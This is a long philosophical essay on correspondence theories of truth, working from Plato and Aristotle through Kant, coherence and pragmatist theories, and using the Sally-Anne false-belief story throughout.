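# Correspondence theories of truth: how they work, their main objections, and whether they are needed to separate true from false thought

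## What it is for a thought to be true or false

On a correspondence theory of truth, a thought or statement is true because it stands in a certain relation to reality, and false because it does not. In *Truth and Theories of Truth*, a handbook survey, Panu Raatikainen finds the idea in Plato and Aristotle, and then in brief remarks by Descartes, Locke, Hume, Kant and others, many of whom seem to have taken it for granted. Detailed versions date only from the early twentieth century, when G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell defended correspondence against its rivals. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the idea can be made precise and whether it is needed.

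Psychologists tell young children a story in which Sally puts a marble in a covered basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a lidded box. When Sally comes back, an experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Children under about four say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used the story in a 1985 study of autistic children, and it has become a standard test of whether a child can recognize that someone else has a false belief.

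To answer correctly, as Leslie (2000) explains, the child has to take into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. The marble's real position doesn't help predict where she will go, but it does explain why she will lift the cover and find nothing. So anyone who wants to follow the whole episode has to track separately where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, and notice when the two differ. They can differ without any change in Sally. If Anne had left the marble alone, Sally would have come back in exactly the same state of mind and walked to the same basket, and her belief would have been true.

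In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay for an online forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) used this story to argue for correspondence. Sally's belief is a pattern of activity in her neurons and the marble is a small plastic ball, so anyone who calls the belief false is comparing two very different things. Yudkowsky distinguishes beliefs from reality because a person's beliefs determine what they predict, while only reality determines what then happens. Someone who firmly believes that they can fly may step off a cliff, but they will still fall.

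That gives us a use for "belief" and "reality" but, as Yudkowsky saw, not yet for "true". We can always replace "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and that's false" with "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and it isn't there". Yudkowsky imagines a solitary, hand-designed AI that records its own beliefs about the sky, looks out of the window, sees night where it expected day, and corrects the record. It can do all this without a notion of truth, but it would need one to state general lessons, such as that accurate maps are more likely than inaccurate ones to get people to the airport on time, or that nobody gets an accurate map of a city by sitting at home with their eyes closed.

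This seems right as an argument for having a general notion of truth, but it is weaker as an argument for correspondence. "True beliefs tend to produce correct predictions" sums up an endless list of cases (Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and it is, and she finds it; Jane believes that the sky is blue, and it is, and so on). Deflationists think the word "true" is for summing up such lists, and that there is little or nothing more to say about truth.

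### Truthbearers, truth conditions and the equivalence schema

Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a truthbearer. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a truthbearer, and so is the sentence "The marble is in the basket", but the marble itself is not. "Sally's belief" can mean a state that Sally is in, which began when she put the marble down and will end when she lifts the cover. It can also mean what she believes, which a friend of hers might believe too. What they both believe is a proposition. The word "thought" is ambiguous in the same way. If we call Sally's state true or false at all, it is only because what she believes is true or false.

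Many philosophers therefore treat propositions as the primary truthbearers. On this view, a sentence is true because it expresses a true proposition. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this to calling food healthy because it contributes to the health of whoever eats it. Sentences make awkward primary truthbearers because "The marble is in the basket" is true before Anne's visit and false after it. Belief states are awkward because the truth of a belief can depend on the truth of something the believer doesn't believe. Suppose Sally comes back, sees Anne grinning, and now believes only that the marble is in the basket or in the box. Her belief is true only if one of the halves is true, but she believes neither half, and perhaps nobody else does either. Truth must therefore also apply to things that are not believed. Propositions can be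 true without being believed, but philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and some deny that there are any. The choice of primary truthbearer matters in disputes about correspondence, because a philosopher can consistently hold a deflationary view of true propositions and a correspondence theory of true sentences.

A truth condition is how reality must be for a given truthbearer to be true. The truth condition of Sally's belief is that the marble is in the basket. When Anne moves the marble, this condition stays the same, but reality no longer meets it. A false belief has a truth condition just as definite as that of a true one.

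The equivalence schema is a pattern for stating truth conditions:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

Putting the same declarative sentence in both places gives an instance. For example, the proposition that the marble is in the basket is true if and only if the marble is in the basket, and false if and only if it is not. There is also a version for sentences, on which "The marble is in the basket" is true if and only if the marble is in the basket, but this version depends on what the words mean. If English speakers had used "basket" for boxes, the sentence would have been true in the afternoon and false in the morning, but the proposition would have had the same truth condition.

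Hardly anybody rejects the schema. Horwich's *Truth* (1998), the best-known defence of the view that the schema is all the theory of truth we need, observes that defenders of the traditional theories usually question whether it is complete, not whether it is correct. Someone who thinks that truth is correspondence can accept every instance, and so can someone who thinks that truth is coherence among beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists and traditional theorists disagree about whether the instances need an explanation. Traditional theorists think the nature of truth explains why the instances hold, while deflationists think nothing deeper explains them.

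Yudkowsky's essay originally credited the logician Alfred Tarski with defining truth by a series of sentences such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". A commenter objected that Tarski used these sentences as a test that any proposed definition must pass, and that proponents of many kinds of theory claim to pass it. The commenter added that a list of all the emperors of Rome gets every case right but is still a poor definition of "emperor of Rome", since it rules out by definition any history in which Julius Caesar became one. Yudkowsky changed "defined" to "described". The complaint about lists has less force against the schema for propositions, at least if its instances hold in every possible history, which is how Horwich understands them. But the main objection stands, because other theories of truth are also compatible with the schema, so nobody can claim it for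 correspondence alone.

### Truth apart from belief, justification and usefulness

Believing something, however strongly, does not make it true. Russell (1912), in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of an introductory philosophy book, gives the example of believing that Charles I died in his bed, when he died on the scaffold. The belief is false because of an event that happened long ago and outside the believer's head, so it is false no matter how vivid it is or how carefully the believer arrived at it.

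Care in arriving at a belief is part of what philosophers call justification. Sally put the marble in the basket herself, covered it, and has no reason to think that anyone has touched it. Her belief that it is still there is as well justified as most beliefs about where things are, but it is false. A stranger who walked in and guessed "the box" would be right without any justification. William Alston made the general point in a presidential address that a statement's truth or falsity depends on how things are with whatever the statement is about, not on our reasons or evidence for it.

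Some philosophers have tried to reconnect truth and justification by saying that a belief is true if it would be justified in ideal conditions, or if inquirers would eventually settle on it. This handles Sally's case, since under better conditions she would have looked in the box. But as Raatikainen argues, there are plausibly many truths about the remote past that no further inquiry would uncover, because all the evidence has perished. It is also hard to explain ideal justification without saying that it reliably leads to truth, which makes the account circular.

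Truth is also different from usefulness. People often attribute to William James the view that a true belief is one that is useful to hold, though it is unclear whether he held it in so simple a form. Moore replied in 1908 that many truths are of no use to anyone and that some false beliefs help the people who hold them, as when a person's confidence rests on a flattering mistake about themselves. If Anne had shut a wasp in the box with the marble, Sally would have been better off with her false belief. It may also be useful for one person to believe something and for another to believe the opposite, but the two beliefs cannot both be true. James later insisted that he meant useful "in the long run and on the whole", which answers the wasp example but not obviously the other objections. Truth and success are still connected, and an account of truth ought to leave room for explaining how.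 Sally wants the marble and looks where she believes it to be, and if her belief is true, the marble is there.

### Definition and criterion, concept and property

A definition of truth is an account of what being true consists in, whereas a criterion of truth is a test for finding out which thoughts are true. Lifting the lid of the box is an excellent test of whether the marble is inside, but the marble's being in the box doesn't consist in someone's lifting the lid. Russell insisted on keeping the questions "What is truth?" and "What beliefs are true?" entirely separate, and thought the second much harder. He used this distinction in his case against the coherence theory. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fitted everything we know but was quite different from the real one, so truth cannot consist in fitting in with our other beliefs. Fitting in can still be a good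 test of truth, once we have some truths for a new belief to fit in with.

Liam Kofi Bright (2019), in *Truth in the Culture War*, uses an example to draw the same distinction between what makes a claim true and how we could check it. If a bucket is at your feet, you can check the claim that it holds nine rocks by counting them. If the bucket is on a planet around a distant star, it is very hard to say how anyone could check, or whether anyone could. In both cases, whether the claim is true depends on how many rocks are in the bucket. Bright was correcting the writer Peter Boghossian, who had described the correspondence theory as including the idea that we can know objective truths through evidence and reason. The theory does not include that idea, and it is compatible both with everyone being deceived about nearly everything and with the existence of clairvoyants who never need evidence.

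Not everyone accepts the distinction between a definition of truth and a criterion for it. Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, held that our conception of a thing consists entirely of our conception of its practical effects. For someone who believes that, a definition of truth with no bearing on how we investigate is empty. Critics regularly accuse such people of confusing definition with criterion, but this assumes the distinction they reject. The bucket example is a better reply, because the test changes completely while the truth condition seems to stay the same.

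The concept of truth, which you grasp when you understand the word "true", also differs from the property of truth, which true thoughts have. Jeremy Wyatt illustrates the difference with simultaneity. Many people think of it as absolute, so that two events either happen at the same time or do not. But the property their concept picks out is relative, and nobody could have discovered that by reflecting on the concept. Most correspondence theorists today aim to define the property of truth. They do not claim that "true" is a synonym of "corresponds with a fact", so it is no objection to them that ordinary speakers do not have correspondence in mind when they use the word.

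### Three questions about telling true from false

The claim that we need correspondence to tell true thoughts from false ones can mean at least three things, and people who argue over it don't always mean the same one.

The claim that correspondence is needed to separate true from false thought may be about what the difference between them consists in. Suppose Sally believes her marble is in the basket where she left it, but Anne has moved it. Sally's belief is false, but the same belief would have been true if Anne had left the marble there. Correspondence theories, coherence theories and deflationism are all answers to the question of what that difference consists in.

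The correspondence theory may instead be a claim about how we find out which of our thoughts are true. Sally finds out by lifting the cover. Correspondence doesn't help her, because she can check whether her belief corresponds to reality only by looking for the marble. Some philosophers have concluded that the theory is useless, or even that it makes truth unknowable. But if the theory is only a definition of truth, its failure as a test is not by itself an objection.

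The remaining possibility is a claim about what it takes to have the idea of a false thought. A three-year-old who fails the Sally and Anne test can still be wrong about where a marble is, and can correct the mistake after finding the basket empty. Such a child has true and false beliefs and can tell them apart in practice but, on the usual reading of the test, lacks the idea that a belief can be false.

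That reading needs some defending, because the child may simply find the task too hard. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that addresses this worry, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs a ball in a basket, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. This is meant to be as difficult as the original task, but it does not involve anyone's thoughts. The photograph is out of date, but it accurately shows the basket as it was when Sally took the picture. Sally's belief in the original story is false because it is about where the marble is now. So the idea of a false thought arguably requires the idea of someone being wrong about how things are, and not just the idea of a picture that no longer matches the scene.

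Four-year-olds can tell true thoughts from false ones without a theory of truth. Correspondence may still have something to do with what they have grasped, since children can learn to use a concept years before they can understand an explanation of it.

### The general correspondence claim

Russell set three requirements for any theory of truth. It must allow for falsehood. It must make truth a property of beliefs and statements, so that a world of matter with no one to think about it would contain no truths. And it must make the truth of a belief depend on something outside the belief. The third requirement led him to correspondence. Sally's case illustrates it, since her own state of mind has little to do with whether she is right.

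In its most general form the claim is that a truthbearer is true if and only if it stands in a certain relation to a certain portion of reality. In symbols, with x for the truthbearer:

x is true if and only if ∃y (xRy & Fy)

On a correspondence theory, a thought x is true when it stands in some relation R to something of kind F. Philosophers have filled in R and F in many ways. For R, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists agreement, conformity, copying, picturing, signification, representation, reference and satisfaction, among others. For F, it lists facts, states of affairs, situations, events, objects, properties and more. Some of these differences are only in wording, but others affect what the world must contain. If the thought that the marble is in the box is true because it pictures a fact, the marble's being in the box, then the world must contain facts as well as marbles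 and boxes. A theory on which the thought is true because "in the box" applies to the marble may not need facts.

The formula covers only truth, so falsehood needs its own clause. The simplest is that a truthbearer is false when there is no such y. Sally's belief is then false because nothing in reality corresponds to it, which raises the question of what she believes. One reply is that her belief does correspond to something, the marble's being in the basket, which is a state of affairs that does not obtain. But then reality must include a great many states of affairs that do not obtain.

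## How a thought can be false: Plato to the medieval logicians

If nothing in reality corresponds to Sally's belief that her marble is in the basket, it can seem that she believes nothing. In that case she has no belief, and so no false one. Some of the Greek teachers of argument whom Plato called sophists argued in this way that nobody can say or think anything false.

In Plato's *Euthydemus* (translated 1924), the sophists Euthydemus and Dionysodorus put a comic version of the argument that nobody can speak falsely to a young man named Ctesippus. They argue that whoever speaks tells of something that is, and whoever tells what is tells the truth. A liar would have to tell what is not. But speaking is a kind of doing, and nobody can do anything with what is not, because it is nowhere. Ctesippus answers that a liar does somehow speak of what is, "only not as it is". This is quite a good answer,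 but the sophists turn it into a joke about speaking badly of bad people.

Dionysodorus then argues that people cannot contradict each other either. If two people give the description of a thing, they say the same, and if one describes something else, they are talking about different things. He accepts that there is no false opinion and no ignorance. Plato has Socrates reply that he has heard this argument from many people, that the followers of Protagoras made great use of it, and that it seems to overturn itself along with everything else. Dionysodorus has just challenged Socrates to refute it, but if nobody speaks falsely, there is nothing to refute. This is a reason to think the argument is wrong, but it doesn't show which step is mistaken.

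A more careful version appears in Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated 1921):

1. Whoever has a belief believes some one thing.
2. Whatever is one thing is something that is.
3. So whoever believes what is not believes nothing.
4. Whoever believes nothing has no belief.
5. So nobody can believe what is not.

If a false belief is a belief in what is not, there are no false beliefs. Socrates supports the first two steps by comparing belief with the senses. We can see, hear or touch only what is there, so Sally can't touch a marble in the basket when the basket is empty. The comparison supports those steps only if believing is like touching in this respect.

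The phrase "what is not" is also ambiguous. Classical Greek had no separate verb for "exist", so the phrase could mean what doesn't exist or what isn't the case. Paolo Crivelli (2012), in *Plato's Account of Falsehood*, describes how some modern philosophers use this distinction to answer the argument. They say that Sally believes a proposition, which exists whether or not it is true. The proposition "is not" only in the sense that it is not true, so step 3 doesn't follow.

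Plato did not take this way out. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates considers whether a false believer mistakes one real thing for another, such as the ugly for the beautiful. But someone thinking of both would hardly tell himself that the ugly is beautiful, and someone thinking of only one could not mistake it for the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato had no good answer until he wrote the *Sophist*.

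### "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus flies"

The speakers in the *Sophist* want to define a sophist as someone who produces false appearances, but they expect him to reply that false appearances don't exist. The philosopher Parmenides had taught that nobody can think or speak of what is not. The main speaker, a visitor from Parmenides' home town of Elea, agrees that we can't speak of nothing, but denies that using "not" always means doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* explains that the mistake was to think that "not" indicates an opposite, when it need only indicate something different. Someone who is not large may equally be small or of middling size.

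The visitor then looks at what a statement is. According to Plato's *Sophist* (translated 1921), reciting "walks, runs, sleeps" or "lion, stag, horse" states nothing. A statement must join a name to a verb, as in "a man learns", and it must be about something.

Theaetetus, who is sitting in front of the visitor, supplies the example. "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus flies" are both about him. Plato's visitor explains that a speaker who uses the first says of Theaetetus things that are, while a speaker who uses the second says of him things different from those that are. Theaetetus is real, and so is flying, since birds do it. The second speaker has therefore said something, because he has ascribed to a real person a real activity that the person is not doing. The visitor extends this to thought by treating thinking as the soul's silent conversation with itself.

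On this solution, Sally can believe that the marble is in the basket without there being a single item, the marble's being in the basket, for her to believe. Her belief is about the marble, and it ascribes to the marble a place, inside the basket, where things can be and where this marble was until Anne moved it. Crivelli emphasizes that for Plato a speaker always deals with two things. In a passage that the philosopher Paul Livingston quotes in a review of the book, Crivelli compares this to playing the violin. The violinist uses a violin and a bow in a single act, each in its own way, without assembling them into a third object.

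Theaetetus is both snub-nosed and sitting. Being snub-nosed is different from sitting, but it isn't false that he is snub-nosed, so "different" needs a more exact reading. Crivelli takes Plato to mean that flying is different from *everything* that is true of Theaetetus. Other scholars take "different" to mean "incompatible", though nothing in the text suggests that Plato changed the meaning of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article prefers a reading that compares only properties within the same range, such as sizes. On this reading, it is false that Theaetetus is flying because he is at rest, which rules out flying.

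On Crivelli's reading, Sally's thought is false because being in the basket is not among the things true of the marble. On the encyclopedia's reading, a thought is always false because something true of the object excludes what is thought of it. Here, the marble's being in the box excludes its being in the basket. Crivelli's reading is about what the falsehood consists in, not how Anne discovers it. So it is no objection that Anne can know Sally is wrong without surveying everything true of the marble, though this may make the encyclopedia's reading seem truer to life.

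### What Plato left unsolved

Plato's answer works only if the name stands for something. "Pegasus flies" is about nobody, and the visitor still holds that a statement about nothing is not a statement. So Plato has answered the sophists' argument for thoughts about Sally, but not for a child's belief that Father Christmas is on the roof. The child seems to be mistaken, rather than to have thought nothing at all.

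Many thoughts also don't ascribe anything to a thing. Crivelli's examples include "It is raining" and "If it is day it is light". We might find two smaller statements in the second, each with its own subject, but the speaker asserts neither. Philosophers who believe in propositions have less trouble, because they can say that the speaker asserts one conditional proposition. Crivelli guesses that Plato avoided propositions because he thought there would be no falsehoods without minds to make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later philosophers who explained truth by matching a predicate to an object ignored the difficulty with other kinds of thought.

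Negative statements are less of a problem. Theaetetus is sitting, so a speaker who says "Theaetetus is not sitting" falsely denies something that holds of him. Plato can reply that his formula covers only affirmative statements, or that the speaker wrongly ascribes not-sitting to Theaetetus. Crivelli finds both replies in the dialogue.

Livingston raises the harder question of how the things that words stand for are joined. In "Theaetetus flies" the words are joined, but Theaetetus and flying are not, so Plato's account of how words combine doesn't answer it. In earlier dialogues Plato had said that things "participate" in kinds, but Livingston doubts that the *Sophist* makes participation any clearer. He also warns against saying that the speaker joins the things, because whatever makes a true sentence true would then begin to exist only when someone first uttered the sentence. More than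 two thousand years later, Russell had similar trouble explaining what holds the parts of a false belief together.

### Aristotle's definition

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, adopted the analysis into subject and predicate and gave the best-known definition of truth in ancient philosophy. In *Metaphysics*, he says that we speak truly when we say of what is that it is, or when we say of what is not that it isn't. If we say the opposite in either case, we speak falsely.

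"Is" here can be read as short for "is so-and-so" rather than as "exists", as Crivelli sets out in *Truth and Excluded Middle in Metaphysics Γ 7*. Any general term can replace "so-and-so". That gives four cases. If the marble is in the box, it is true to say that it is and false to say that it isn't. If the marble is not in the box, it is false to say that it is and true to say that it isn't.

Aristotle used the definition to help show that everything either is so-and-so or is not. In one reconstruction Crivelli considers, Aristotle asks us to suppose that a marble neither is in the box nor is not in it. By the definition, someone who says it is in the box then speaks neither truly nor falsely. But the argument also assumes that anyone who affirms or denies something speaks either truly or falsely. Crivelli objects that a person who doubted the conclusion would probably doubt this premise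 too. The definition explains what truth and falsehood are, but it doesn't obviously guarantee that every statement is true or false.

Correspondence theorists and deflationists both claim Aristotle as a predecessor. Correspondence theorists point out that on his definition the truth of what we say depends on how things are with what we are talking about. Deflationists reply that he mentions no facts and no relation of correspondence. If we apply his definition to an example, we get "to say that the marble is in the box is true if and only if the marble is in the box", which is hardly more than an instance of the equivalence schema. The Logic Museum's *Truth (Aristotle)* concludes that it is unclear which kind of theory he had in mind.

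I think the definition is neutral, because it relies on the words "say of", which Aristotle doesn't explain here. A correspondence theorist will expect a theory of truth to explain how someone manages to say something of a marble. A deflationist can agree that this needs explaining but treat it as a question about meaning.

Elsewhere Aristotle sounds more like a correspondence theorist. Later in the *Metaphysics* he writes that people think truly when they think that separated things are separated and combined things are combined, and are in error when their thought is contrary to the state of the objects. In the *Categories*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he says that a man's sitting underlies the statement that he is sitting, which makes the man's sitting look very much like a fact. In *De Interpretatione* he calls thoughts "likenesses" of things.

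Aristotle never defined truth as likeness, though according to the encyclopedia such a definition would have suited his philosophy of mind. The definition would have needed care, because a thought of Theaetetus might be like Theaetetus without being true or false. Aristotle held that truth and falsehood require combining thoughts. A false thought can also be an excellent likeness of something, as Sally's belief is of the scene she left behind.

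### Agreement with things, and truth clause by clause

Medieval philosophers developed both sides of Aristotle's account. Those who favoured the idea of likeness described truth as an agreement between thought and thing, which was already an old idea. In the second century BC, the sceptic Carneades reportedly taught that an impression is true when it accords with its object. Philoponus, a later commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which belongs to the shoe and foot together.

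In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas defined truth as the *adaequatio*, or equation, of thing and intellect, and his formula became standard. He credited it to an earlier philosopher, Isaac Israeli, but scholars have not found it in Israeli's works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aquinas meant the equation to work in both directions. A judgment is true because it conforms to a thing, but a thing or person can also be true by conforming to a thought. A true friend, for example, matches our idea, or God's idea, of what a friend should be. Most analytic philosophers today ignore this second use of "true".

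Applied to judgments, the formula states the general correspondence claim but gives very little detail. The word "thing" suits the marble, but a judgment that the marble is in the box does not conform to the marble alone, since it would be the same marble if it were in the basket. And "equation" or "conformity" names the relation but does not explain how a judgment could be equal to anything outside the mind.

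In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham and John Buridan followed Aristotle's plainer definition. Logicians of this kind often said that a sentence is true if and only if, as it signifies, so it is. The words "as" and "so" express the correspondence, and "it" doesn't commit anyone to a special class of things for true sentences to match. Ockham and Buridan then gave truth conditions for each grammatical form of sentence. They applied this account to thoughts as well, because medieval philosophers generally took the primary truthbearers to be mental sentences, with a grammar of their own.

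For Ockham, a simple affirmative sentence such as "Socrates is a man" is true when its subject and predicate stand for the same thing. "Every man is an animal" is true when the predicate stands for everything that the subject stands for. A sentence made with "or" is true when at least one of its parts is true, so its truth doesn't require an either-or thing in the world to match it.

This method also deals with empty names. "Pegasus flies" is false because "Pegasus" stands for nothing, and so can't stand for the same thing as the predicate. "Pegasus does not fly" is true for the same reason. Ockham accepted the odd consequence that "A chimera is a chimera", taken literally, is false. That consequence may be worth accepting, because the method also lets us say that a child who believes that Father Christmas is on the roof has a false belief.

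A critic could still object that a list of clauses leaves out what all true sentences have in common. Ockham and Buridan could answer that a sentence is true when things are as it signifies. But they would then need to explain signification, much as Aristotle needed to explain "say of".

### Berkeley's objection

The early modern philosophers mostly went back to the view that truth is agreement between thought and thing. They also tended to believe that we think by having ideas, which represent things outside the mind. If ideas represent things by resembling them, truth seems to be accurate resemblance.

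George Berkeley argued in 1710 that an idea can resemble only another idea. Suppose our ideas are copies of originals outside the mind. If we can perceive the originals, Berkeley said, they are ideas themselves. If we can't, we are claiming that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something nobody could touch, which he thought made no sense. He was attacking the belief in matter, and does not seem to have offered a theory of truth. But if truth is likeness and Berkeley is right, no thought about anything except ideas can be true.

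One reply is that the likeness may be in structure. A paper street map differs from the town in size and material, but we can pair marks on the map with places in the town so that the marks are arranged in the same order as the places. If the mark for the church is between the marks for the school and the station, then the church is between the school and the station. The matching relations can even be of different kinds, as in a mercury thermometer, where a longer column corresponds to a higher temperature.

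So Berkeley's examples of colours and shapes don't settle the matter, because two things can share a structure without looking or feeling alike. Even on his own view, ideas come one after another in time, and a series of them could occur in the same order as a series of events outside the mind. Berkeley could still raise the separate objection of how we would know that it did.

Structural likeness can also explain error, much as Plato's account did. A map with the church on the wrong side of the river has a mark for a real church and puts it at a real location, but the church is not there. Structural likeness is less helpful with Ockham's either-or sentences, since it is hard to draw a map that shows the church is on one side of the river or the other without showing which. Something also has to determine which marks stand for which places, because under a different pairing the same marks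 might fit a different town.

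## Whether thoughts can be compared with reality: Kant to the present

We can check a street map by comparing it with the town. Many philosophers have thought that we can't check a thought this way, because we can't observe reality without thinking about it. When Sally lifts the cover and sees an empty basket, she forms another thought, that the basket is empty. If truth is agreement with reality, it can then seem that nobody will ever find out which thoughts are true. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued along these lines, and Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, lists Gottlob Frege, John Dewey, Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson among the many later philosophers who did the same.

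### Kant's comparison argument

A famous version appears in a logic handbook of 1800, which Gottlob Jäsche compiled on Immanuel Kant's behalf. The handbook is not a very reliable guide to Kant's mature views, but Vanzo finds the same argument in transcripts of Kant's lectures. Kant's word for a truthbearer is "cognition". The argument runs:

1. A cognition is true if it agrees with its object.
2. To establish whether a cognition agrees with its object, we have to compare the two.
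3. We can compare the object with our cognition only by cognising the object.
4. So we only ever compare one cognition of the object with another.
5. So we can't establish whether any cognition agrees with its object.
6. So we can't establish whether any cognition is true.

Kant doesn't state step 2, but the argument needs it. The step from 4 to 5 also needs support, since one cognition might be good evidence for another. To support it, Kant borrows an example from the sceptics. Someone makes a statement in court and calls a witness whom nobody knows, and the witness tries to establish his own credibility by testifying that the person who called him is honest. Similarly, if Anne had left the marble alone, Sally would have lifted the cover and seen it, but her glance would have supported her belief only for someone who already trusted it.

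Kant called this a circle. The circle is in verification, because we can check our cognitions only by relying on other cognitions. Frege later argued that every definition of truth is also circular, in that it uses the notion it is meant to define, but Kant's argument gives no reason to think so. Suppose that a coin is genuine if the royal mint made it, that we can identify genuine coins only by their certificates, and that we can check certificates only against other certificates. We might never be sure that any coin was genuine, but there would be nothing wrong with the definition.

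Some scholars think the argument led Kant to give up the definition of truth as agreement. Vanzo disagrees, having found at least eleven sentences from 1781 or later in which Kant endorses it, while nearly all the passages that seem to reject it are earlier. Kant called the definition "nominal", meaning that it is correct but doesn't let us tell which cognitions are true. He did think a universal test of truth was impossible. Such a test would have to work for every cognition, and so ignore the differences between their objects, but a cognition's truth depends on whether it agrees with its own object. Logic provides only a weaker test, whether a cognition is consistent with itself, and Sally's false belief passes it.

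Philosophers have drawn three conclusions from the comparison argument. Sceptics accept that we can't tell true thoughts from false ones. Putnam found that unacceptable and rejected the definition in step 1. Berkeley held that the argument works only if the objects of our thoughts are independent of our minds, and concluded that they are not. Vanzo places Kant nearer to Berkeley. Kant believed that the objects we experience are appearances, which depend partly on how our minds perceive and think, so we don't have to get outside our minds to reach them.

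So rejecting mind-independent objects doesn't require rejecting correspondence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites J. M. E. McTaggart as someone who believed that reality is mental and that truth is correspondence to it. But anyone who holds both views still has to explain Sally's mistake. Even if the marble depends on her mind, her believing that it is in the basket can't put it there.

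### Truth as coherence

If we can only compare thoughts with other thoughts, perhaps truth is a relation between thoughts. On a coherence theory, a belief is true if it fits into the right system of beliefs. Harold Joachim defended an early version in *The Nature of Truth* (1906), where his main target was correspondence to fact. He thought that only a complete system of knowledge could be wholly true, and that any single judgment is at best partly true. This makes it hard to say what is wrong with a false judgment that isn't also wrong with every other judgment, and Joachim admitted at the end of the book that he had not explained error.

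In the 1930s Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers, held that we compare statements with statements, never with "the world". If an observer's report conflicts with the rest of science, scientists may revise their theories or throw out the report. Moritz Schlick, another member, objected that a consistent fairy tale would then be as true as a work of history.

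Around 1940, Brand Blanshard argued that truth is coherence because coherence is how we test for it. We judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else we believe, including what we have just seen. If truth were something other than coherence, he thought, we would have no reason to expect beliefs that pass this test to be true. But a good test of truth need not be what truth consists in, just as fever is a good sign of infection but is not the infection itself. Blanshard could reply that doctors can examine an infection in other ways and so learn that fever goes with it. He would then need the comparison argument to show that nobody can examine correspondence in other ways.

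The standard difficulty for coherence theories is that rival systems of belief can each be coherent. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket fits her memory of putting it there and everything else she believes. Anne's belief that it is in the box fits everything else Anne believes equally well. If a belief is true when it coheres with the believer's other beliefs, then both beliefs are true, though the marble can't be in both places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherence theorists often escape the contradiction by treating one belief as true for Sally and the other as true for Anne. But then they can't explain what Sally got wrong.

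A coherence theorist can instead pick out one system as the right one. Blanshard chose an ideal system that includes everything, and Carl Hempel, defending Neurath's side, suggested the system that scientists actually accept. But Russell's imaginative novelist could write a consistent story in which scientists accept something different. To rule the story out, we have to appeal to what scientists really accept. If the truth about what they accept is also a matter of coherence, we have to say which system it coheres with, and the same problem arises again. If it isn't, at least one truth doesn't consist in coherence.

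Blanshard's ideal system handles Sally's case better, because it has to accommodate what she would see if she lifted the cover. But the choice between systems then depends on experience, and what Sally would experience depends on where the marble is, so it is hard to see how truth could consist in coherence alone.

### Truth as what works, or what inquiry settles on

Pragmatists explain truth by starting from what people do with their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* traces their accounts to Peirce, who identified truth with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and James, who explained it by how useful it is to believe something.

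Raatikainen's objection about the remote past, for which all the evidence may be lost, applies to Peirce's proposal. Fennell, in *Pragmatism and Post-Truth*, adds a dilemma for anyone who defines truth as what people would be justified in believing in ideal conditions. If those conditions are far beyond our reach, we cannot check whether a belief would be justified in them, just as we cannot check whether it corresponds to reality. If they are within reach, truth comes close to being whatever a community has good reason to believe at the time. But people once had good reason to believe that the earth was flat, even though it was not.

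James wrote that "truth happens to an idea", which invites the same complaint. Fennell argues that James was describing how a belief comes to be accepted as true, and builds on this to claim that beliefs keep becoming better justified but never become finally true. This view avoids the absurd result that the earth changed shape. But when Sally finds the basket empty, she seems unable to call her earlier belief simply false, and could say only that it used to be well supported and no longer is.

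Moore's objection to James, that some false beliefs are useful, applies in science too. Newton's mechanics is less accurate than Einstein's relativity but easier to calculate with, so it is more useful for designing cannons. A second objection concerns the meaning of "true". We can sensibly ask whether it is useful to believe what is true, and the answer may sometimes be no. *The Appeal of Absurd Theories of Truth* points out that if "true" meant "useful to believe", we would be asking whether it is useful to believe what it is useful to believe. A pragmatist who is defining the property of truth rather than the word can ignore this second objection, but still has to answer Moore's.

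### Comparing models with models

The cannon example comes from *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, a 2015 post by "pragmatist" on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published his essay. The post restates the comparison argument in terms of models. Someone who complains that a portrait has the scar on the wrong cheek is comparing the portrait with what they see, and for this purpose they treat their eyesight as a direct view of reality. A psychologist who studies eyesight treats it as another model that may be wrong, and checks it against instruments. But people designed those instruments using further models, so "pragmatist" concludes that nobody can ever compare a model with reality itself.

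Comparing models with each other can show only that they cohere. The poster rejects the idea that truth is coherence, because it implies that someone floating in a void with perfectly consistent hallucinations would have the truth. Success in action involves the world, since the world can make our actions fail. A correspondence theorist might answer that success is a sign of correspondence, but the poster asks how anyone could know this without an independent way to measure correspondence. It would be simpler to say that truth is practical success.

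The first commenter replied that being unable to justify a claim about correspondence doesn't make correspondence the wrong definition of truth, and pointed out that acting to achieve a goal is itself an experiment, whose result we learn through our models. The second reply is especially damaging because it applies to the poster's own test. To find out which of several models is best for staying alive, the poster suggests dividing graduate students into groups, making each group live by a different model for thirty days, and counting the survivors. But whoever counts the survivors has to look at them, and looking can't give good enough access to the students if it doesn't give good enough access to the marble.

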